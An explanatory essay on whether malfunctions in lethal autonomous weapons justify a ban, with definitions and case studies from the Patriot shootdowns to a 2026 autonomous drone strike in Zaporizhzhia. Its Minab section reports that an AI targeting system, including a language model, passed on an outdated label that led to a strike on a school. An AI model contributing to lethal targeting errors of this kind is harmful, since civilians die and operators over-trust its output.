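# Malfunctions in lethal autonomous weapons: a ban, or testing, verification and fault-tolerant design?

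## What is the dispute, and what counts as a malfunction?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have had defensive guns of this kind since 1980. States have discussed the wider class since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty forum that works by consensus. Part of the dispute is whether states should forbid these weapons because they could kill the wrong people when a sensor breaks or software misreads a scene, or whether engineers should improve them, as they improved aircraft and cars.

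In late 2026, the Pentagon was setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). But about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban, partly because of operational risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A ban here means a legal prohibition on developing, holding or using a class of weapons, whether total or limited to some types or uses.

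### Autonomous weapons and human control

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Most people borrow the one in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive first issued in 2012 that sets American policy. That definition depends on what the operator does, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. It leads to three arrangements, known in the literature as human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop.

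A weapon has a human in the loop if a person approves each attack. Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, for example, detects and tracks incoming fire automatically, and a person then has a moment to decide whether to shoot, as the strategic analyst Monika Chansoria describes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists debate *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*. "Fire and forget" missiles are also in this class, because a person picks the target and the missile only homes in on it. They can still hit the wrong thing, so the Department of Defense relies on the crew's tactics to make it likely that only the chosen target is in the missile's field of view when its seeker switches on.

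With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The standard example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided, computer-controlled gun that shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they reach the ship. An operator who had to approve each shot would often be too late.

When a human is out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack. Russia's V2U drone comes closest to this. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls the V2U fully autonomous but also finds that no country has yet fielded a drone that does everything from navigation to attack without help. The V2U is better treated as a borderline case than as proof that such weapons are in general use.

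Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on what "select" means. Under the American directive, a person who sends a missile against a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected the target, so the missile is semi-autonomous. If the same missile searches an area for any tank of a given model, it is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a selected group. Heather Roff, who also wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, considers a weapon that hunts for a preset radar signature or shape merely automatic, because a human chose what it looks for. She considers a weapon truly autonomous only if it can learn and change its intermediate goals after launch.

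The amount of operating experience available to study depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. The directive includes supervised guns such as Phalanx, which have been in service for more than four decades. The Congressional Research Service separates supervised weapons from lethal autonomous ones, which it describes as not yet in widespread development, so its definition leaves very little experience to study. People may disagree about the safety record of autonomous weapons only because they are counting different weapons.

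A newer dispute concerns software that runs only at the command post. Programs that merge sensor feeds, rank targets and assign drones to them can do most of the selecting before any drone takes off. CSIS wants the American definition to cover such programs. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

### Failure, accident and malfunction

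The clearest definitions of failure and accident are in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). It uses the Pentagon's definition of failure, which is any actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as designed. A failure need not hurt anyone. An accident is a failure that harms people nobody meant to harm, or that does harm at a time or place nobody intended. In a factory, harm is enough to identify an accident, but weapons are meant to do harm, so the definition has to refer to what their users intended.

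A missile that drops into an empty sea has failed, and if it lands on a fishing boat, it has also caused an accident. On UNIDIR's definition, a defensive gun that does not fire when it should has failed without causing an accident, even if sailors die, because the enemy's missile kills them. Designers face a trade-off, because a gun that holds fire whenever its data are doubtful will hit fewer airliners but also stop fewer missiles. The Department of Defense openly accepts this trade-off. In its directive, it seeks to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never firing. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty that both prohibits and regulates autonomous weapons, cites the directive's definition of failure as recognition of the weapons'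 weaknesses and risks.

A wrongful engagement is an attack on a person or object the users did not mean to attack. Fratricide is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

"Malfunction" is the least precise term in this dispute. People ordinarily use it for at least five different events, and engineering helps with some much more than others.

A malfunction may be a broken part, such as a sensor that fails or a steering-fin motor that jams. Engineers have long experience with such failures and handle them mainly through fault tolerance, the ability of a system to keep working, or to stop safely, when a part fails.

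The software may contain an error that makes it do something its programmers did not intend. Testing finds many such errors, and mathematical proof can rule out some kinds.

Correct software may also meet conditions that its designers did not foresee. In UNIDIR's example, a weapon is cleared to attack any unidentified vehicle in an area, and an ambulance or a bus full of civilians drives in. Nothing has broken, and the code is as its designers wanted it. This case is harder to distinguish from a software error with machine learning, where a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of written rules. UNIDIR retells a story, possibly apocryphal, about a network that was supposed to recognise tanks in photographs but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, and so had no faulty line of code to correct. Engineers can limit a weapon to stated operating conditions, meaning the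 places, targets, weather and duration it has been tested and approved for, and can make it stop when it detects that it has left them. This is only a partial remedy, because they cannot list everything that may turn up on a battlefield.

An enemy may jam a weapon's radio links, send it false signals (spoofing), set out decoys, break into its software or use civilians as shields. Protection against known tricks is ordinary engineering work. But unlike a bearing, which wears out at a rate engineers can measure, an enemy studies the protection and tries something else, so past failure rates are a poor guide to future ones.

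Finally, people may aim a working weapon at the wrong thing. In October 2015 a crewed US gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Afghanistan. Clear displays and good training make such mistakes rarer, and the Department of Defense requires both, but fixing the weapon would not correct a false intelligence report. In mixed cases, a computer proposes a wrong target and a tired operator accepts it. Psychologists call the habit of trusting machines too readily automation bias.

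Strictly speaking, only the broken part and the software error are malfunctions, because they originate in the weapon's own hardware or software. This distinction weakens careless arguments on both sides. Even if engineers eliminated malfunctions, a weapon could still be fooled by a decoy or mishandle an ambulance it wasn't designed to expect. People with ordinary weapons also attack the wrong targets, which campaigners have to explain if they count every wrongful engagement against autonomy.

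### What the law of war asks

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three basic duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack.

Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. It is easy to classify a warship far from any shipping lane, but not a fighter without a uniform. Roff quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that "'combatant' is not a visual category".

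Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, see no obvious way to turn that weighing of unlike things into criteria a program could apply.

The principle of precaution requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do what is feasible to check the target, choose means and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. An unsupervised weapon makes this duty harder to meet because time passes between activation and attack with nobody watching who could call it off.

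These duties fall on people, so a wrongful engagement by a defective weapon is not automatically a violation. Whether it is one depends on what the commander knew and what care the commander took. A lawful attack can end in an accident. Accidents can also happen where this body of law does not apply, such as on a peacetime patrol. UNIDIR complains that the diplomatic talks had focused on legal responsibility for attacks and largely overlooked that wider danger.

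### Two meanings of verification

The word "verification" causes trouble because engineers and diplomats use it for unrelated things.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. An engineer might prove, for example, that a weapon's control logic never sends a firing signal while the safety switch is on. The proof covers every case the model allows, which no number of tests can do, but it applies only to the model and that property. UNIDIR wrote in 2016, before much of the research on the question was done, that nobody could produce such proofs for machine learning systems. Military documents also use "verification" more broadly. The Pentagon's "verification and validation" is any disciplined check that a system meets its requirements, and much of it is testing.

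Treaty verification means checking that states comply with an agreement. Inspectors can look for missile silos or stocks of nerve agent, but autonomy is harder to find. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Paulo Santos points out that a remotely controlled weapon can look the same from outside whether a person or a program makes the targeting decision. Santos also estimates that an existing robotics laboratory could take only weeks to build a crude robot that tracks and fires on anything that moves.

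Success in one kind of verification does not bring success in the other. A state could prove its firing logic correct and keep the proof secret. Inspectors could confirm that a state has no banned weapons without learning anything about how reliable its permitted weapons are.

### Who holds which position

The best-known call for a ban is an open letter that AI and robotics researchers presented at a conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. By 2018 more than 3,700 researchers and 20,000 other people had signed it, among them Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, according to Ganascia and colleagues, who reprint the text. The signatories ask for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This would not cover cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones if humans make all the targeting decisions, and the word "offensive" excludes defensive systems such as Phalanx. The letter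 never mentions malfunction. The signatories argue that an arms race would make autonomous weapons cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and put them in the hands of terrorists and dictators. Someone who accepts that argument would want the ban even if the weapons worked perfectly.

Ganascia and colleagues object that the letter's idea of autonomy is obscure and its forecast unsupported. They also call the demand redundant, wrongly claiming that the United States had adopted a ten-year moratorium in 2012. The 2012 document was the first version of the Pentagon directive, and according to the Congressional Research Service, American policy does not prohibit developing or using such weapons.

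The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, has pressed for a ban since 2013, chiefly to protect civilians. Roff also supports a ban, but only on weapons that learn, and worries that these could go wrong by getting beyond their makers' control. Roff would regulate weapons that are merely automatic.

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, favors certification instead of a ban, meaning that a responsible body would have to formally find that a system meets a stated safety standard before anyone uses it. The two positions can be closer than they sound. UNIDIR describes the option of a moratorium that lasts until states agree on how to prevent accidents and check compliance, with whoever wants to introduce the weapon having to show that it is safe. This rule would work as a ban at first and as certification later.

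Santos prefers case-by-case regulation. Authorities would examine each weapon during development, restrict its targets, and prohibit its deployment if it could not comply with humanitarian law. Whoever ordered its use would be responsible for the result, and nobody could use "system failure" as an excuse. Santos, a pacifist who would sign a ban on any weapon, still signed the 2015 letter despite doubting that a ban on autonomous weapons could work.

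Paul Scharre (2023), who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, holds another view, that people should remain able to approve or halt attacks because they can catch failures that designers missed. He made this case in a 2016 report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. UNIDIR, which cites that report, is less confident in the human safeguard. Aircraft have crashed while the autopilot was working correctly because the pilots misunderstood what it was doing.

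## How have automated and autonomous weapons gone wrong?

In most of the known cases, a person could have stopped the attack and did not. The best-documented cases come from air defence, where crews have seconds or minutes to decide what a radar contact is. The victims are often allied pilots, which gives armed forces a reason to investigate. Typically, a computer or its crew misidentifies a friendly or civilian aircraft as a threat, nobody catches the mistake in time, and somebody authorises the shot. Two exceptions are a South African gun that fired in 2007 without anyone meaning it to, and a Russian drone, apparently steered by nobody, that killed three people at a filling station in Ukraine in July 2026.

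### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based air-defence system. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, its computer classifies them, and its launchers fire interceptors at those classified as hostile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed everyone aboard. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, reconstructs both events from Army and Pentagon sources.

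On 24 March a battery tracked a British Tornado jet, and the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars and would have been a valid target. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have exposed the mistake, but it failed. In IFF, a radar sends a coded radio signal and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies. The battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, and the operator accepted the computer's classification and approved the shot.

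In January 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported that identification friend or foe (IFF) had "performed very poorly". It said this was "not exactly a surprise", because IFF had done the same in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix a known fault. A separate Army investigation criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question".

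The operator's main evidence about the aircraft was the computer's own label, so the operator's approval was hardly an independent check. Scharre nevertheless counts the classification software, the IFF equipment and the operator as three independent safeguards that all failed at once. Treating the approval as a separate check overestimates how safe the arrangement was.

After the Tornado, the Army kept its Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April a battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Electromagnetic interference had probably created the false track, possibly because the Army had set up its radars in a non-standard arrangement. The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was in auto-fire mode, so making it ready caused it to fire, and the operator either did not know this or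 had forgotten it. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18C fighter nearby and killed the pilot. Army investigators never established why it hit the jet, but its seeker may have switched on and found the jet.

This second shootdown is more relevant to autonomous weapons, because once the battery was ready it could fire without anyone's approval. It also shows how a safety measure can interact badly with the rest of a system. The Army had added the standby step to keep a person in charge, but in auto-fire mode, switching the battery from standby to ready caused it to fire.

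According to the Defense Science Board, part of the problem was that the Army had designed the Patriot to operate largely automatically against heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Patriot crews now train on scenarios like those of 2003 to counter unwarranted trust in the system.

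The Patriot's error rate depends on whether the shootdowns are counted against engagements or against encounters with friendly aircraft. Patriots made 11 engagements during the campaign, so the two fratricides were 18 per cent of the total, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. But 60 batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such encounters, the two shootdowns amount to one error per million. Both calculations are sound, but the low rate would matter to a pilot flying past a battery and the high rate to a commander deciding whether to believe the next alarm. The board argued that a very small chance of error still kills people if there are enough encounters.

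### USS Vincennes, 1988

Crews can also misread correct information from a machine. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised system that tracks targets by radar and controls the ship's missiles. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. They radioed warnings and got no answer, and some of them reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The captain authorised the launch, and the ship fired two missiles.

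Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry. The data Aegis had recorded showed that the airliner had been climbing the whole time and sending a civilian transponder code. One operator had reported a military code, but it probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the identification equipment pointed at the airport. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. The inquiry attributed the crew's errors to stress and to unconsciously making the data fit the attack they expected.

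Better design could have made this human error less likely, although no part had broken and the software had no known error. The ship's large screens did not show altitude. During a gun battle, crew members had to read it off a small display and compare successive numbers to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended that the Navy put altitude on the large screens and consider marking contacts as ascending or descending.

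### The gun at Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at the South African army's training ground at Lohatla, an Oerlikon 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along the line of neighbouring guns. It killed nine soldiers and wounded 14.

Accounts of the cause differ. An army spokesman, Brigadier General Kwena Mangope, told reporters that the computerised gun seemed to have jammed, and that there was then some sort of explosion before it fired uncontrollably. Press reports suggested a possible software fault, and people still cite Lohatla as the case of a robot cannon that killed its own side. The military's board of inquiry later blamed a mechanical failure.

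A worn or broken part endangers the people around one gun until somebody replaces it, but a software error is present in every gun that runs the same program. Lohatla was a malfunction in the strict sense, and the deadliest one described here. But neither account suggests that the gun's computer mistook the soldiers for a target, so the accident is weak evidence about machines that choose what to attack.

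### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Twenty-one years after the Tornado was shot down, American forces again fired on friendly aircraft while identification equipment was faulty. The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025 as part of a package. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) describes the package, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the investigation.

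In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group, were firing drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. An F/A-18F Super Hornet that had been refuelling other jets was coming in to land on the carrier. The crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg, which ran the group's air defence, mistook the jet for a Houthi cruise missile, and the ship launched an SM-2 interceptor at it. The two aviators saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit, and rescuers picked them up.

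About a minute later, the Gettysburg launched a second interceptor at another Super Hornet. The pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

Investigators found problems that went back weeks. The Gettysburg had sailed with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning the American strikes that preceded the Houthi attack. Its IFF failed intermittently in several ways. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, an account of the investigation, puts the average at 11 breakdowns a day. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also been dropping out. That night the cruiser had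 reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was down. The crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

The investigation still held the captain responsible, because the captain could have understood and reduced both the equipment problems and the crew's weaknesses. It found the decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). According to The Maritime Executive's *USN Reports on Incidents During Truman's Deployment Citing Human Errors*, people up and down the chain of command had relied too much on technology instead of judgement.

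The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025, began 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies. Part of the IFF fault was a software problem that affected ships across the fleet. This supports the engineers' side, because the Navy found a specific defect and began fixing it everywhere. But only sustained combat made the Navy act, and the Defense Science Board had complained about the same kind of delay with the Patriot in 2005.

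*Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) reports that on 27 February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, newly arrived in the Red Sea, fired two SM-2 missiles at an American MQ-9 drone. Both missed. The drone was flying with its transponder off. The Germans had asked nearby allies about it before firing, a check that should have protected it.

### The drone at Zaporizhzhia, 2026

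On 6 July 2026 a Russian attack drone exploded at a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. That evening the regional governor announced that two people had died and nine were wounded, including an eight-year-old boy (РБК-Україна, *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені*, 2026). The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

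On 24 August The New York Times reported that software had chosen the drone's final target without a human pilot. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing model. Three days before the deaths, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) had reported that Russia was deploying an AI-equipped version in large numbers.

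#### The evidence for autonomy

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the newspaper's investigation and reports what Ukrainian experts, officers and forensic investigators found. The drones had video cameras but no antennas that would have let an operator control them. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. It was not encrypted, so the experts could look at the stored terrain images, which the drone could compare with the ground below to stay on course. They also read code that, by their account, listed the kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

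The target list is stronger evidence than the missing antenna. The missing antenna rules out a pilot on a radio link, but a drone that flies to fixed coordinates would also have no antenna and transmit nothing. Such a drone would not need a target list. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* makes a similar inference about the V2U from the missing communications equipment, the onboard computer and the drones' behaviour in flight.

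Outsiders can check only part of this account. The investigators belong to one side of the war, and Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins. But Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. There is good evidence that Russia has built drones of this type, but weaker evidence that this one chose its own target.

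Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely right, the drone may not meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon. People sent it to a particular filling station, where its software had to find a target, such as a propane tank. That arguably makes it semi-autonomous, like the missile sent against one formation of tanks. But Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, told the newspaper that "machines are making decisions to strike".

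#### Malfunction, misrecognition or deliberate strike?

The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach to the tanks, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The governor first said the drone had hit the grounds of the filling station and damaged cars there, so the exact point of impact is uncertain.

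If the drone hit the wall, it failed, but it is harder to tell whether it malfunctioned. The navigation software may have contained an error, or a steering part may have jammed. It is also possible that everything worked, but the drone was a cheap model designed without any way to detect a building in its path. Nobody has published evidence that shows which explanation is correct.

According to published accounts, the drone was flying towards the kind of object its makers had trained it to find, at the place its operators had chosen. Nothing suggests that it misidentified its target. Mistaking a parked car or a group of people for a propane tank would have supported the common fear that software cannot tell civilians from military targets.

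The choice of location explains most of what happened. RFE/RL's *Russia Targets Ukrainian Gas Stations With Drone Strikes* (2026) reports that Russian forces destroyed more than 150 Ukrainian filling stations over about three months in 2026 with Geran-2 drones, a different model. УНН's Russian-language report *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* (2026) describes another drone strike on a filling station in Zaporizhzhia, about three days after the deaths, that killed one person and wounded three. Under international humanitarian law, a filling station is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action.

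Most likely, the drone was deliberately sent to attack a civilian site, and a navigation failure made it explode in a different place. Without that failure, it would have blown up propane tanks at a filling station with people around, and could easily have killed more of them. Better obstacle avoidance would have made this weapon more reliable, but it would not have made anyone in Zaporizhzhia safer.

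The attack does not seem to have slowed either side's experiments. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says the country is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea. By late August there were no reports of deaths from those tests.

### Limits of the accident record

Seven incidents in 38 years are too few to estimate how often a modern autonomous weapon would hit the wrong target, and most involved older automated systems with a person nominally in charge. Only the second Patriot shootdown and the Zaporizhzhia strike involved a weapon that attacked without a person approving that shot.

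These cases are also a poor guide to how useful human supervision is, because they leave out the times it worked. When an operator recognizes a false alarm and declines to fire, there is no wreckage and usually no inquiry, so nobody knows how many such refusals there have been for each loss like the Tornado or the Super Hornet. In five of the seven cases, a person approved the attack or took the step that set it off, but that figure doesn't show how often operators prevent accidents.

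The cases that become public are not a random sample either. An air force notices when one of its jets fails to return, and surviving aviators can describe what they saw. The Gettysburg's attack on the second Super Hornet became public as part of an inquiry into the loss of the first. When a weapon kills civilians on the enemy's side, its users may never learn of it or may not want to publish it. A drone without a radio link, for example, cannot send back a picture of what it hit.

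Most official findings come from the armed forces that fired the weapons. The US Navy published an unusually detailed account of the Gettysburg shootdown but blacked out the names of those responsible and any punishments. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had no obligation "to publish those results to the world". There is no public inquiry into Zaporizhzhia by the side that launched the weapon. Such secrecy also limits what other designers can learn.

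### The cases by cause

The table sorts the incidents by the five causes that people commonly group under "malfunction". Most incidents appear more than once because they had several causes. None appears under enemy interference, because no inquiry found that an enemy had jammed or deceived the weapon. This is weak evidence that the weapons can resist interference, because Iraq in 2003 and the Houthis in 2024 were much weaker at electronic warfare than Russia or China would be.

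| Cause | Contributed | May have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Broken part | Gettysburg (failing data link, radar trouble on the early-warning aircraft) | Lohatla (the military inquiry's finding); Zaporizhzhia |
| Software error | Gettysburg (fleet-wide identification fault) | Patriot and Tornado; Lohatla (early press reports); Zaporizhzhia |
| Conditions the designers did not foresee | Patriot and F/A-18 (false missile track, probably from interference) | Patriot and Tornado; Zaporizhzhia (building in the flight path) |
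| Enemy interference | None | None |
| People aimed the weapon at the wrong thing | Patriot and Tornado; Vincennes; Gettysburg; Hessen; Zaporizhzhia (by deliberate choice of a civilian site) | Patriot and F/A-18 (operator unaware of the firing mode) |

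## Does the risk of malfunction amount to a case for a ban?

Rifles, artillery and crewed aircraft also kill the wrong people, and few people want to ban them for that reason. A case for banning autonomous weapons because they fail therefore needs more than a list of failures. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Autonomous weapons will sometimes attack the wrong people.
2. Engineers cannot bring the harm below an acceptable level, or cannot show that they have done so.
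3. Weapons under human control would do less harm.
4. A ban would reduce the harm more than rules on design and use.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If people make more mistakes than machines, a ban could lead to more deaths, and if states would evade a ban, it might change very little. The next four sections test the first two premises by examining whether accidents are inevitable and how far engineers can prevent them or measure the risk. This section examines the other two by comparing machines with people and a ban with regulation.

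### When people choose the wrong target

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The pilots were enforcing a no-fly zone in daylight. They flew past the helicopters to identify them but mistook them for Hinds, Soviet-built helicopters that Iraq used. Electronic identification did not correct the mistake, partly because the helicopters were transmitting the wrong code for that area. The crew of a radar aircraft overhead had earlier tracked the helicopters as friendly but did not warn the pilots.

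Five years later, on 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. The bombs worked and hit the coordinates the crew had. The Central Intelligence Agency had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms-procurement office nearby, but its staff had estimated the office's position from street addresses, and military databases still listed the embassy at an old address. George Tenet, the agency's director, gave Congress this explanation that July, but the Chinese government did not accept it.

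Both cases count against assuming that a human decision is safe, but the mistakes were very different. The F-15 pilots misjudged what they saw, and better sensors or calmer judgement might have saved the helicopters. The bomber crew in 1999 had no chance to notice the error because it was in the file.

### The school at Minab, 2026

The deadliest recent case also began with an old file, but this time software helped produce a target from it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and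 14 adults.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite analysis showing that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. Images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to a summary of American reporting by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026). The target data that the Defense Intelligence Agency passed to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, still labelled the building a military target, according to The New York Times (2026).

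Central Command was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. The system included Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier reports cited by The Decoder. Bloomberg's sources, as summarised by EconoTimes, said that Maven recommended sites that included the school, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Some had expected the program to flag out-of-date entries. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

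CNN's sources were more critical of the staff. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates their claim that, for the sake of "expediency", officers ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. So it is unclear whether the staff relied on getting a warning they never received or ignored warnings they did receive. Both could be true if the alerts and the recommendations came from different programs.

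Outdated data is the best-supported cause. The software's role is less certain, because the Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October 2026 and most of what is known comes from anonymous officials. Maven did not misread a picture, order the attack or steer the missiles in any of these accounts. It quickly passed on a false label, and staff drew up lists of proposed targets in minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts.

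The mistake did not require AI either, as the embassy bombing shows. Wes Bryant, a targeting adviser at the Pentagon until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common. Minab is therefore poor evidence that a machine chose badly where a person would have chosen well, and better evidence that a person's approval can be nearly worthless. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. If so, that person may have known little about the building beyond its label, like the Patriot operator who accepted the computer's classification of a British jet in 2003.

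A defender of autonomy could even cite the case, since a missile able to recognise a playground as it approached might have broken off the attack. But somebody would have had to train it to do that, and armed forces would have had to let it abort a strike they had ordered.

### Could machines do better?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued for years that autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes than soldiers. In the book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Systems* (2009), Arkin points out that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire in a doubtful case and let the other side shoot first, which is hard to ask of a soldier. It has no fear, anger or wish for revenge. It can also combine reports from many sensors quickly, and it would not misread them to fit an expectation, the way the crew of the Vincennes did. Arkin proposed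 an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against coded rules and block any that broke them. Arkin would accept a robot that makes mistakes, as long as it makes fewer than soldiers would in the same situation.

There is good evidence that soldiers fall short. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. There is no comparable evidence that a robot would do better at choosing whom to attack in a real battle.

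Heather Roff doubts that the robot could make the choice at all. Her reply in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists starts from Russell's remark that "combatant" is not a visual category. Someone without a uniform is a lawful target because of what that person is doing, and no list of shapes or heat signatures defines the activities that count, so a sharper camera does not help. Tags that a weapon can detect would not protect civilians, because only one's own side would wear them. Roff also warns against extending the good reputation of precision bombs to autonomous weapons. Precision is the chance that a bomb lands on the chosen spot, but an autonomous weapon has to choose the spot itself.

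Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) adds that telling a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier trying to surrender, often means judging intention from tone of voice, facial expression and body language. Paulo Santos objects that some programs may match faces better than people can. That would help identify a person, but Roff is asking what the person is doing.

Roff's point is strongest in a street where fighters and residents look alike. It is weaker at a distance, where people cannot hear tone of voice either. The F-15 pilots of 1994 glimpsed only an outline, and a drone operator sees much the same picture as the drone's computer receives. Roff and Human Rights Watch were writing in 2015 and 2016, and software has since become far better at interpreting scenes in context. Their doubts about what programs will ever be able to do therefore carry less weight now than the observation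 that even a perfect picture may not show who is a fighter.

Few measurements have been published. Air Force Times reports Pentagon figures from 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are too old to describe current software, and they cover only object recognition, which is one part of deciding whether to attack. They still show why a single average is a bad basis for comparison, because a program that is tolerable in clear weather can be useless in fog.

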